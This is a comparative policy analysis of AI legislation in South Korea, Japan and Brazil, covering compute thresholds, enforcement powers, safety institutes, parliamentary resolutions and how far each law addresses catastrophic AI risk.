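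"High-impact" AI is AI that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in certain areas of use. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas, including energy, drinking water, medical devices, police use of biometric data, hiring and loans, transport, and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add others by decree. One of the ten areas, the safe management of nuclear materials and facilities, covers software that helps run a reactor but would not cover a chatbot that explains how to build a bomb.

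Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes safety duties on models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The act left that amount to a decree, which set it at 10²⁶ operations. Officials call these systems "high-performance" AI.

| | High-impact AI | High-performance AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Use in a listed area | At least 10²⁶ training operations, with further risk criteria |
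| Main duties | Risk management, explanations, user protection, human oversight, documentation | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life cycle; monitor and respond to safety accidents |
| Reporting | Keep records of the measures taken | Submit results to the ministry |
| Impact on rights | Must "make efforts" to assess it | No separate duty |

The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a single system can fall under both headings. For example, a hospital product built on a very large model might do so. The paper also mistakenly gives the threshold in operations per second, as does the transcript of Bengio's evidence in Canada.

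Article 32 is short and names no specific danger. A developer could reasonably conclude that it must test whether its system could help with biological weapons, since that is a risk to life, but the statute doesn't explicitly require this. According to Baker Botts, an American law firm, the ministry's draft safety notice instead defined which systems require safety measures throughout their life cycle and the submission of results, using the compute threshold and additional risk-based criteria.

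Companies may release a model above the threshold without a licence. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that covered systems "remain deployable" as long as their operators meet the duties. The duties apply to companies that provide AI or use it in products or services. A laboratory that trained a dangerous model and kept it to itself would probably be outside the act, even though Article 32 refers to the whole life cycle. The EU's act is similarly unclear on this point.

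### How many models qualify?

In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* found no known model above 10²⁶ operations. A threshold at that level would therefore have covered no publicly known model when the Assembly passed Article 32 in December 2024.

That has probably changed. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in mid-2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, as they had been, the time from there to the Korean threshold would be:

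log(10²⁶ ÷ (3.8 × 10²⁵)) ÷ log 4 ≈ 0.7 years

That gives a date in the spring of 2025, so several models should have crossed the 10²⁶ threshold by late 2026. An exact count is difficult because developers rarely publish how much compute they used in training. The draft notice also combined the threshold with criteria about risk, so it could leave out a model that exceeds 10²⁶.

The European threshold is ten times lower. A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore presumed to have a duty to evaluate it under EU law, while Article 32 imposes no duty on that developer. Few Korean companies are likely to reach 10²⁶ operations soon because of the cost, so in practice the clause applies mostly to large foreign developers. The act also requires foreign companies of a certain size to appoint a representative in South Korea.

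### Where the clause came from

The duty, the compute trigger and the number seem to have different origins.

Two of the early bills contained a similar duty. The best guide to them is *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), a comparison of 11 bills. Four civil society groups sent it to legislators on 31 October 2024. Jeong's bill had a safety duty for generative AI. A bill by the Democrat Kim Woo-young would have made developers of "high-risk" general-purpose foundation models report on their training data, safety evaluations and cybersecurity. Kim's was the only one of the 11 to define such models. It also kept the old principle of permitting first and regulating later, so he is unlikely to have been hostile to the industry.

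The four groups thought neither bill went far enough. They asked for safety duties on general-purpose AI "above a certain standard", and cited the EU's act and the US executive order as models. Seven weeks later, the merged bill reached the Judiciary Committee with a compute trigger. The timing suggests the groups may have influenced the bill, but eight more bills went into the merger, and any of their sponsors, or the ministry, could have copied the trigger from abroad on their own.

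The ministry cited the American standard of 10²⁶ operations when it explained its choice of threshold. President Trump had revoked the executive order that set that standard on 20 January 2025, the day before South Korea promulgated its act.

Foreign law influenced the rest of the act too. Choi, the law professor from the September hearing, wrote in IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that the act's concepts and duties drew on international discussions, including the EU's AI Act. An analysis from NYCU, a Taiwanese university, also finds similarities with Canada's failed bill, such as the category of high-impact systems.

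The Seoul summit is a weaker candidate. It made AI safety a matter of national prestige, but critics said the bill the ministry was promoting at the time lacked safety provisions.

The four groups supported their request with examples such as an industrial robot that crushed a worker after mistaking him for a box, and a bank that dismissed 240 call-centre staff after it introduced an AI service. They did not base the request on extinction or AGI. They also backed the emergency stop function proposed in Jo In-cheol's bill, though they wanted it for high-risk AI. The proposal would have appealed to people worried about loss of control, but the final act has no article on it.

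South Korea therefore meets the last of the five tests for catastrophic risk, because a duty for the largest models is in force. Kim Woo-young's proposal arguably meets the fourth. Evidence for the first three is missing. If the warnings influenced the law, they probably did so indirectly, through American and European rules that Korean drafters copied. AGI timelines do not appear in these accounts.

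### The AI Safety Institute

The summit's influence on the Korean AI Safety Institute is clearer. South Korea had agreed at Seoul to support a network of such institutes, and its own opened within ETRI in November 2024, a month before the act passed. Only two of the 11 bills that the civil groups compared, Jeong's and one by Ahn Cheol-soo of the same party, provided for an institute. The groups supported creating one, although they distrusted almost everything else in Jeong's bill.

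Article 12 of the act now gives the institute a legal basis. It says the minister "may" operate such an institute, so a future minister could close it without breaking the law. The institute also belongs to the ministry that promotes the AI industry, which is the conflict Greg Sadler had described to Australian senators.

### What happens to a company that ignores the duty

A breach of Article 32 does not lead directly to a fine. The ministry has to go through several steps:

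1. It finds or suspects a breach, or receives a complaint.
2. It demands documents or sends officials to investigate.
3. If it confirms the breach, it may order the company to stop or correct it.
4. If the company disobeys the order, the ministry may fine it up to 30 million won, about US$20,000.

The investigations that Park objected to in December 2024 thus make the duty enforceable. Companies can also be fined for failing to tell users they are dealing with AI or failing to appoint a local representative.

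The maximum fine would not deter anyone able to train such a model. Gladstone AI's low estimate of the computing cost of GPT-4 was $40 million, about 2,000 times that fine. The EU's maximum is at least €15 million. The order is a greater threat than the fine. *The Law of Stop* (2026) counts it among legal powers to halt an AI system, and reads it as allowing the minister to make a company stop providing high-impact AI until it has the required safeguards. The same power covers Article 32. A company that wants to keep doing business in South Korea would find it awkward to defy the order and pay the fine, but under the act doing so would cost it little.

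The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Industry representatives had asked for two to three years at another Assembly hearing on 25 February 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. They also complained about the Act's provisions on high-impact AI, watermarks and investigative powers.

### Too weak and too burdensome

Chang and colleagues think the act gives way to industry on nearly every point. It bans no use of AI, gives people no clear remedy when an AI system harms them, and has no direct penalty for breaking the high-impact duties. Their argument is about rights, but they quote the interim version of the *International AI Safety Report*, which is best known for its account of catastrophic risk. The interim version warned that competition between countries could lead to deregulation, and they call South Korea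 a prime example.

The defence exemption matters for both concerns because the act doesn't cover military systems, which are among the more likely places for an AI failure to kill many people.

The technology industry complains that the act regulates too much, and badly. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours light rules, calls the compute threshold blunt and says the law burdens companies with paperwork when it should measure how their systems perform. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025), an American trade group, had "serious concerns" about the draft decree, including its rules on transparency, high-impact AI and impact assessments. Its opening list of concerns does not include the threshold. That makes sense, because the threshold of 10²⁶ operations matters to only a handful of companies in the world,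 while labelling rules affect even a small café chain with a chatbot.

ITIF has a point that the threshold is blunt, but performance-based oversight also needs a first filter to decide which models to test. A better criticism is that the act requires risk assessment without defining what a good assessment includes, whereas the EU's code of practice names four risks that every signatory must assess.

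IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* also notes that the statute gives little detail on which companies in the supply chain must meet each requirement. If a Korean start-up sells a service built on an American model, it has no practical way to assess how that model behaved during training. The ministry had to deal with such questions in the decree and guidelines.

### The first year in force

The act and its decree took effect on 22 January 2026. Its duties for frontier AI were not the world's first, because the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025, though the Commission could not yet enforce them. South Korean officials described their country's duties as a world first, according to Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

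The Assembly had already amended the act on 31 December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the amendment renamed and enlarged the presidential AI committee and defined training data, among other changes. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's official list of articles (2026) includes three with inserted numbers, one on helping pay for the use of AI products and two on research institutes. The list still includes the heading of Article 32. The science committee had scheduled a hearing for 9 December 2025 on five more bills, all to promote the industry (MLex's *Public hearing set for South Korea's proposed AI promotion laws* (2025)).

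By then Bae Kyung-hoon, who had asked the Assembly for minimal standards in 2024, was the science minister responsible for enforcing them. In August 2026 the government issued national AI ethics principles, with three core values and seven guidelines. Experts cited in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) said the principles amounted to a broad declaration of values.

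On 3 September 2026, Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party and colleagues introduced a bill to fill the gap on rights. It would let people demand an explanation or a review of an AI decision. *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의…공공서비스·국민 권리 강화* (김, 2026) describes the bill as a supplement to an act designed around industry, technology and safety, though the civil groups would dispute that the act was designed around safety.

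In September, a study group moved from discussing changes to the act to drafting them, and it is looking at AI agents and AI that controls physical machines (이, *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*, 2026). In November, Ha Jung-woo, the standing vice-chair of the presidential AI committee, said other ministries would have to write their AI laws around the act so that companies could predict the rules (조, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*, 2026).

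## Japan's AI Promotion Act in the Diet

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, five months after South Korea, but the law gave the government no power to fine companies. Committees in both houses of the Diet, Japan's parliament, attached requests to the bill. They asked for research into keeping AI in line with human values and asked the government to consider binding rules if existing law proved inadequate. A year later, as officials worried about AI models that could help hackers, the government promised to review the law.

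### Advice without penalties

The Cabinet Office's November 2025 summary of the AI Promotion Act describes an AI Strategy Headquarters that is led by the prime minister and includes every cabinet minister. The government must write a basic plan for AI policy and issue guidelines that follow international norms. Businesses "must cooperate" with public measures on AI.

The act lets officials collect information, investigate, and analyse cases in which AI has damaged people's rights or interests. They can then give companies guidance, advice and information, but the act has no penalty for companies that ignore the guidance or advice.

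If a foreign company's chatbot helped someone in Japan design a toxin, the police could pursue the user under ordinary criminal law. Officials could study the incident and advise the company to add safeguards, but they could not fine it under this act for refusing. In South Korea, by contrast, the science ministry can order a company to correct a breach and impose a modest fine if it disobeys.

Analysing harm after it occurs suits deepfakes and discrimination better than catastrophes, which a government needs to prevent. The act does let officials gather information before harm occurs, and it includes a clause on reviewing the law.

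### The government's reasons

As in South Korea, officials settled the main choices before legislators saw a bill. An expert group studied the options from mid-2024 and published an interim report on 4 February 2025. The Cabinet Office had already prepared an article-by-article explanation of the draft bill in January. At the group's meeting that day in February, the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, said the aim was to minimise risk, maximise benefit and become the world's "most AI-friendly country". He called this stance unshakeable, according to Cabinet Office minutes.

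The government's summary of the bill gave two reasons for a new law. Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many of its people were uneasy about the technology. The summary supported both points with international comparisons:

| | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who use generative AI | 9% | 46% | 35% | 56% |
| Companies that use it in their work | 47% | 85% | 73% | 84% |
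| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 39% | 74% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 65% | 56% |

Private investment in AI in Japan came to about $0.7 billion in 2023, roughly a hundredth of the American figure.

The last two rows are hard to reconcile with the bill. Japanese respondents were the most likely of the four groups to want regulation, yet the government's law relies on advice. The survey figures don't show what kind of regulation people wanted. Clear guidelines might reassure some of them, but people who distrust the current rules have little reason to feel safer just because officials may now advise companies.

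Fear may also explain only part of the low adoption. Shoji Watanabe, a former senior Cabinet Office official for AI policy, gave several causes in a September 2025 talk that included his personal views. He said that many people did not see what AI was good for and that few organisations had enough technical staff of their own. He also mentioned worries about malfunctions. Safety rules would directly address only the last of these three problems.

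In its summary, the government said Japan needed the new law "in addition to" the criminal code and the laws for particular industries. The binding rules would remain in the older laws, and the new act would add coordination and advice.

This division handles a fraudster using a chatbot or a company selling an AI medical device reasonably well, because existing laws cover both. It works less well for a general-purpose model, which belongs to no single industry. Criminal law punishes people for what they do and doesn't normally require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. If a system escaped its developer's control by accident, perhaps no one would have committed a crime.

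### A question about AGI

While the government was preparing the bill, a participant at a study group hearing in the second half of 2024 asked an industry speaker about regulating AI "such as AGI" that greatly exceeds human intelligence, or regulating with future risks in mind. According to Cabinet Office minutes, the speaker replied that the field was at an early stage and that nobody agreed on what level of ability would count as AGI, so researchers should first establish what level models had reached. The speaker had already told the group that existing law could deal with AI's new risks and that the government should add narrow rules only where it found a gap.

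The point about definitions was fair, and Antoine Guilmain later made a similar point about superintelligence to Canadian legislators. But a regulator doesn't need a definition of AGI to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Measuring what models can do, as the speaker suggested, would require such tests, and the government would then have to decide whether to require developers to run them.

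The exchange shows that the people preparing the bill had considered rules for AI that exceeds human ability before they settled on a law without them. It took place outside the Diet, so legislators may not have heard or questioned the claim.

### The votes

The bill went first to the Cabinet Committee of the House of Representatives, the lower house. The governing Liberal Democratic Party and Komeito had lost their majority in that house in October 2024, so they needed opposition votes. The Constitutional Democratic Party, the largest opposition party, and Nippon Ishin no Kai, a centre-right party, voted for the bill. The Communists and Reiwa Shinsengumi, a left-wing party, voted against it.

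Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025), which covers the debate from the Communist side, dates this vote to 18 April. The committee's resolution is dated 24 April, the day the full house passed the bill. The upper house committee adopted its own resolution on 27 May, and the bill became law the next day. Most of the act took effect on 4 June, when the government promulgated it, and the rest on 1 September.

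Before the lower house committee voted, Tetsuya Shiokawa, a Communist, argued for a ban on the military use of AI. His demand was broader than Kim Yong-min's in Seoul, where the dispute was over exempting defence systems from South Korea's act. A ban would have covered some of the most lethal uses of AI, but not a civilian model that helps someone make a weapon. Neither committee's resolution mentions military AI.

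### What legislators asked for

Committees in the Diet often attach a supplementary resolution when they approve a bill, to tell ministers how they want the law applied. These resolutions have no legal force. The lower house committee's resolution on the AI Promotion Act has 15 points and the upper house committee's has 20, many of them in the same words.

| Subject | Lower house committee | Upper house committee |
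|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Promote research | The same |
| New risks that existing law can't handle | Consider regulation graded by risk | The same |
| Companies that ignore guidance | Consider effective measures where "serious risk" may arise | Consider effective measures, including for overseas companies |
| Accidents | No point on detecting them | Set up ways to detect accidents, or signs of one, quickly |
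| Jobs | No separate point | Study the effects and support retraining |
| Burden on companies | Avoid excessive demands | The same |

In the first point of both resolutions, legislators ask the government to promote research on AI alignment. Anyone worried about losing control of AI would want this research, and legislators seldom request it by name. The term "alignment" suggests that someone involved in the drafting knew the AI safety literature, as "corrigibility" did in the European Parliament's text. But neither resolution names a witness or explains the request. The request follows a sentence about human dignity, and a legislator could have supported it only to prevent chatbots from insulting people.

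The lower house committee's phrase "serious risk" is the closest either resolution comes to mentioning catastrophe. The committee wanted the government to consider how to deal with companies that ignore advice on such risks, and to act on what it found. It did not define the phrase or give an example, so it could mean a biological attack or a large leak of personal data. The upper house committee left out the phrase and applied its version to companies that ignore guidance in general, which covers more companies but gives officials less indication of which cases matter most.

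Both committees also asked the government to consider further rules in case the act proved too weak. These rules would apply to new risks that existing laws and guidelines could not handle, and would become stricter as the risk grew. But the risk must first "materialise". That condition is sensible for scams, because the government can study the first cases and then legislate, but for a disaster that kills many people, the rules would come too late to prevent the first one. A minister could read the condition more broadly and treat a dangerous ability found in testing as a risk that has materialised.

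The committees described AI's progress as accelerating and asked for continual review of the act, the plan and the guidelines. They gave no forecast of AGI, and neither resolution mentions extinction, weapons or a system that evades its operators.

The requests do not meet the third of the five tests because neither committee warned of catastrophe. They also do not meet the fourth because, although alignment research is relevant to loss of control, the committees requested it for AI in general and proposed nothing specific to the most capable models. The resolutions contain nothing on AGI timelines that would meet either test. They do not show whether anyone raised catastrophic risk in the hearings.

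### Can advice bind a foreign developer?

Both resolutions state that foreign companies supply many of the generative AI services people use in Japan. Watanabe thought Japan would struggle to compete on scale in general-purpose models and might do better with small, efficient ones. The models most likely to have dangerous abilities will therefore mostly come from companies whose managers, engineers and computers are abroad.

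The obvious criticism of the act is that an overseas company can ignore Japanese advice without legal penalty. The upper house committee acknowledged this problem when it asked for effective measures against overseas companies. It also asked the government to strengthen international cooperation, which may be the more realistic remedy while Japan has no penalties. If Japan added penalties, an order to stop offering a service would be harder to ignore than a fine, as in South Korea.

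The government's alternative relies on companies wanting to cooperate. In 2023, when Japan chaired the G7, the group published the Hiroshima AI Process code of conduct, which European drafters later drew on. A developer that follows the code accepts duties that Japan's act doesn't spell out, and can report on them through an international framework.

This approach requires little of Japan and spares companies a separate set of national rules. But it works less well with careless developers, the ones a law is most useful against. The Diet committees' only request about the code was that companies reporting under it not have to report the same information twice.

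### The AI Safety Institute

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit and before the Diet considered the act. Its director was Akiko Murakami, a former IBM researcher. The science minister at the time was Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025. As in South Korea, the institute more likely came out of the summits than out of anything said in parliament.

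In September 2024 the institute published guides to evaluating AI safety and to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The government's innovation strategy for 2025 assigned the institute work on AI security, including research and tool development. It also called for the government to collect information on large technology companies' safety measures.

The institute has at least one direct agreement with a frontier developer, a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, which had just opened an office in Tokyo. At a meeting on 4 November 2025, a government speaker welcomed the memorandum and called for strengthening the institute faster (minutes, Cabinet Office, 内閣府). Such agreements give Japanese officials a channel to the people who build these models, but they depend on the company's consent. The act does not require a developer that refuses to sign one to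 submit its models for testing.

Japan arguably meets the weaker form of the last of the five tests for catastrophic risk, because a public institute is working on the safety of advanced AI. The AI Promotion Act contributes little to this, since the institute is older than the act and the act does not require developers of the most capable models to test them.

### A plan that lasted six months

On 2 June 2025, days after the act passed, ministers and the government's AI advisers met to discuss next steps. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba attended, according to 内閣府's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). The first basic plan followed in December under Takaichi.

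In April 2026 officials were still collecting advice on where to invest. A Cabinet Office (内閣府) paper reproduces a working group's comments, including the opinion that models would not come close to AGI soon and that the extreme gains of recent years would not continue. The comment was part of an argument for investing in AI for particular industries, on the grounds that even an excellent model would need a lot of adapting. That argument does not depend on the forecast, because a hospital or factory would have to adapt even a very capable model to its own work.

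The forecast did not match events well. By June the government was already revising the plan because AI had advanced so quickly. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, citing Jiji Press, reported that the draft stressed the growing danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. Under the draft, Japan would work with foreign agencies and AI developers to counter misuse.

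The public had five days to comment on the draft, from 19 to 23 June, and sent about 9,000 responses. At a meeting of the government's expert panel on 26 June, the lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka said he suspected that AI bots had written many of them. The minutes of that meeting show how far the discussion had moved since the Diet passed the act:

- The national cybersecurity office described Project YATA-Shield, a package of defences against AI-assisted attacks. It had warned government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure on 18 May, and had begun using several AI models to deal with weaknesses in important public systems.
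- Ren Ito, a co-founder of the Japanese company Sakana AI, wanted the government to assess both what models could do and how vulnerable Japan's own systems were. He thought it unfair to leave private companies to work out which models they needed for defence.
- Hiroaki Kitano of Sony expected AI to become a scientist in its own right, and warned that a few players might monopolise discovery within five to ten years.

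Kitano's warning is the closest thing in the minutes to a timeline for very advanced AI. He treated it as a reason for Japan to build its own AI for science, and also worried that another country might cut off Japan's access to AI. Yoshua Bengio had expressed the same fear to Canadian senators in March. A government that accepts this argument may want to build powerful models faster, even if it also wants them to be safe.

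The panel's chair, Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, announced a new working group to examine the rules for AI, because the risks of AI and cyberattacks were growing. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, welcomed the draft plan's promise to keep reviewing the act, including Article 16, which covers investigation and guidance. Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, told the panel she would actively review the act and join international talks on governing high-performance AI. She aimed to settle the revised plan in early July.

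Onoda did not say whether the review would lead to penalties or duties for developers. Arisa Ema, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, said that a very small office was already handling AI policy across government. She added that public comments had raised concerns about human rights and the environment, and said that attention to security should not displace attention to human rights and democracy.

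Promoting AI remained the main aim. In slides from July 2026, the Cabinet Office's AI policy unit urged all of society to reorganise its work around AI (AI政策推進室, 2026). It reported that the working-age population outside Tokyo had fallen by about 15 million in 30 years, and cited an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save the labour of 12 million workers.

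## Brazil's Senate bill on AI and its categories of excessive and systemic risk

Brazil's Senate passed a general AI law, Bill 2338/2023, on 10 December 2024, about two weeks before South Korea's National Assembly passed its own. The Senate's text would ban autonomous weapons and set extra duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Debate over the bill was mostly about discrimination, disinformation, copyright and economic competition, although both provisions sound like responses to warnings about catastrophe. The Chamber of Deputies, Brazil's lower house, had not voted on the bill by November 2026, so none of it is in force.

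### A draft finished as ChatGPT appeared

In 2022 the Senate asked a commission of jurists to replace three older AI bills with a single text. Judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva chaired the commission, which was already at work in May, according to the Senate's own record (Senado Federal, 2022). The jurists delivered their report in December, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they did nearly all their work before chatbots became a political issue.

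Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced Bill 2338 in May 2023. Like the European Commission's 2021 proposal, it sorted AI systems mainly by use. Its only sentence on general-purpose systems required suppliers to include the purposes they had indicated for a system in its preliminary risk assessment. This would have done little about misuse, because suppliers don't list harmful uses, such as designing toxins, among a chatbot's purposes.

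On 15 August 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee to examine the bill. Carlos Viana chaired it, Marcos Pontes was vice-chair, and Eduardo Gomes, of former president Jair Bolsonaro's Liberal Party, was rapporteur. The committee had 120 days, according to Senado Federal's *6ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), but took almost sixteen months. It also had seven other AI bills to consider.

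### Fourteen hearings

The best overview of the hearings is *A construção da governança algorítmica no Brasil*, a University of Brasília master's dissertation by Ana Luíza de Oliveira Gomes (2026). Gomes used software to group passages with similar vocabulary from the transcripts of all 14 public hearings. She counted 104 speakers, 89 of them outside guests. Of the five resulting groups, the largest (35.5% of the text) was about innovation and Brazil's place in the world, and the second largest (33.1%) was about governance and risk. The rest was procedure, thanks and informal explanation.

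Neither AGI nor human extinction appears among the five themes or the twenty most frequent words. Witnesses who spoke of risk usually meant more immediate harms. Laura Schertel Mendes, a legal scholar who had served on the commission of jurists, told senators that regulation should mainly aim to reduce bias, discrimination and errors. She cited a survey in which 90% of the people arrested in Brazil through facial recognition were Black. She also warned that generative AI could spread disinformation and harm democracy. Lucas Borges de Carvalho, from the data protection authority, said the whole debate was essentially about balancing fundamental rights and innovation.

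Warnings of catastrophe were not a main subject of the hearings, but these counts can't rule out that someone gave one. The transcripts run to 1.4 million characters, or roughly 230,000 words. A witness who spent five minutes on extinction would have spoken about 700 words, or 0.3% of the total, which is far too few to form a theme.

Witnesses had opportunities to raise catastrophic risk. A hearing on 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, was about the impacts of AI, and Senado Federal's *Resultado da 10ª Reunião da CTIA* (2023) lists risks among its subjects. The guests included Demi Getschko, who runs the body that administers Brazil's internet addresses, and Time'i Awaete Assurini, the president of an Indigenous institute. On 1 July 2024 the committee held another hearing, on how to define excessive and high risk, according to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião* (2024).

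Ana Luíza Gomes also found that hearings with more talk of risk had less talk of innovation, with a correlation of −0.74. She reads this as a deep conflict between protecting people and promoting technology. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because the themes' shares of each hearing add up to 100%, so when one grows the rest must shrink. The committee also invited different kinds of guests on different days, which may also have contributed. The speakers she quotes seem less hostile to each other's aims than the correlation implies. Even Pontes, who feared an extremely restrictive law that would be out of date the day after publication, wanted some legislation.

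### What the Senate's text would do

The bill has separate rules for prohibited uses, for high-risk uses and for general-purpose models.

| Category | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive risk | A weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Ban |
| High risk | Software that screens job applicants | Impact assessment, testing, measures against bias, human oversight |
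| General-purpose or generative AI with systemic risk | The model behind a widely used chatbot | Describe the model, document its risks, summarise its training data |

The bill also bans social scoring, in which the state scores people on their behaviour or personality to decide who gets services or benefits. It prohibits using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime.

The ban on autonomous weapons is the bill's provision most obviously about machines killing people. It goes further than anything in the South Korean or Japanese acts, but it may cover less than it seems to, because the bill exempts systems made and used only for national defence, and armed forces are the most likely buyers of such weapons. A court would have to decide how the exemption affects the ban. The ban also depends on what a system is built to do, so it would not cover a civilian model that helps a user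 make another kind of weapon.

Only the rules on general-purpose models could apply there. Developers of general-purpose or generative systems would have to make a preliminary assessment of the systems' risks, including any systemic risk. Those that found a systemic risk would have further duties, which the summary by the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house, lists as describing the model, documenting the risks and summarizing the training data.

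The Brazilian bill defines "systemic risk" as potential harm from a general-purpose or generative system with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. A model that helped terrorists make a biological weapon would meet this definition, because people have a right to life, but so would a fairly weak model that many employers used to reject Black applicants. The definition doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and it doesn't depend on how capable the model is, whereas the EU's act reserves the term for the most capable models.

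The bill sets no compute threshold either, so no model is exempt just because it is small. But the developer is the first to assess whether its own model poses systemic risk. A company that had never tested whether its model could help with weapons could conclude in good faith that it had found no such risk. Under a compute threshold, the company would at least have to notify someone or run tests before reaching that conclusion.

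The duties resemble Article 28b of the European Parliament's 2023 text more than the final EU act. A developer must record any danger it finds, but the summary lists no level of danger at which the developer must stop. The penalties are more serious than South Korea's and include warnings, suspension or prohibition of data processing, and fines of up to 50 million reais (about US$9 million) per breach, more than 400 times the Korean maximum.

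### How the text changed

Eduardo Gomes's 2024 redraft added the section on general-purpose systems. Business groups were commenting on his preliminary text by 3 May, and Gomes signed a formal report in June. The committee then agreed to allow more amendments and hold more hearings before voting.

According to Senado Federal, amendments extended the general-purpose rules to generative AI. They also added technical documentation and clear instructions to the duties of developers whose systems pose systemic risk, so that companies building on a model would understand how it works. This reasoning was also the European Parliament's main argument for its rules.

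A comparison of the first and last Senate texts shows some parts becoming stricter and others looser:

| Subject | Pacheco's bill, May 2023 | Text passed in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No ban | Banned |
| Predicting who will commit a crime | High risk | Banned |
| General-purpose models | One sentence | A section of their own |
| Preliminary risk assessment | Compulsory for every system | Compulsory only for general-purpose and generative systems |
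| Copyrighted works | Free use in data mining by research bodies, journalists, museums and others | Companies must disclose use and pay; owners can refuse |

The change in the fourth row made the assessment optional for other systems, so a company with a specialised product could more easily treat it as low-risk without checking. Senators kept the assessment mandatory for the models whose uses are hardest to foresee, which was the right choice if they had to give something up.

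The hardest bargaining was over disinformation. Brazilian politicians had fought for years over a separate social media bill, the "fake news bill", and some on the right suspected that the AI bill would revive it under another name. At a meeting on 4 July 2024, one speaker insisted that the AI bill was a different bill (Senado Federal, *20ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2024).

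An attempt to vote on Gomes's report failed. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing newspaper, blamed lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry, along with resistance from the right. On 5 December the government and the opposition reached a deal, and the committee approved the bill without a recorded vote. Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes had removed some passages, in a dispute over whether to require AI systems to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation. Senators also took social media algorithms that select and recommend content off the list of high-risk systems.

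The Senate passed the bill five days later, again without counting votes. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported nearly 200 amendments to the bill. Senators could still register their opposition. Congresso em Foco, a political news site, named three who did, while the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, lists four: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta.

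The section on general-purpose models survived a deal that weakened other parts of the bill. Senators may have valued it, but it is equally possible that almost nobody thought it worth contesting, because the extra duties would apply to only a few companies, most of them foreign, while rules on social media affected every politician in the country.

### Industry, rights groups and artists

Business groups said that the bill was too strict and the Senate was moving too fast. ABES (2023), an association of software companies, argued in a November note that the bill's liability rules and penalties would make Brazil's law one of the most restrictive in the world and drive research away. ABES asked whether Brazil wanted to produce technology or only consume it, and gave the example of models that use data on the country's ecosystems and wildlife to develop medicines. In Fórum Empresarial's *Contribuição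 acerca do Texto Preliminar da CTIA* (2024), 24 organisations from more than ten sectors called for caution and more debate.

The argument about liability deserved an answer, because a start-up can't easily insure itself against harm it can't predict. But the argument was about high-risk products, and a company developing medicines from plant data would have had little to fear from duties meant for systemic risk in general-purpose models.

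Industry representatives also took part in the hearing on self-regulation on 4 September 2024. Senado Federal's *Ata da 22ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024) lists the industry confederation and Courtney Lang, from an international technology industry council, among the participants. Lang supported Brazil's general efforts to build trust in AI, a milder position than that of the Brazilian associations.

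Rights groups wanted the law but thought it too lenient on the police. A member of a coalition of digital rights groups, whom Brasil de Fato identifies as Fernandes, said facial recognition should require a judge's authorisation and a legal basis. Fernandes called using AI to assess the risk of crime "a disaster". The Senate's text largely addressed that second concern by banning such predictions. It was less strict on facial recognition, allowing the police to scan public places in real time in certain cases.

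Artists gained more from the bill than their presence at the hearings would suggest. Ana Luíza Gomes classed only five speakers, or 4.8%, as representing Indigenous people, Black people, workers or artists. The final text would make developers disclose which protected works they use and pay for them, and would let owners refuse that use. Pacheco's bill had contained almost the opposite, a copyright exception for data mining. Testimony therefore can't have been the artists' main way of influencing senators. Someone worried about catastrophic risk could also have influenced the bill in a private meeting, although nothing in the definition of systemic risk suggests that anyone did.

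The three camps' main demands concerned liability, policing and payment. In Australia and Canada, by contrast, specialists in catastrophic risk proposed measures that legislators could copy, such as a safety institute or a registry of large models. Brazil signed the Bletchley Declaration while the committee was at work, so senators did have an official warning to draw on.

### Two years in the Chamber

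The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies, whose president, Hugo Motta, ordered a special committee in May 2025. Luísa Canziani chaired it, and the rapporteur was Aguinaldo Ribeiro, who had handled a tax reform, according to Congresso em Foco. A special committee normally has 40 sittings of the full house to finish its work, but the Chamber can extend the deadline.

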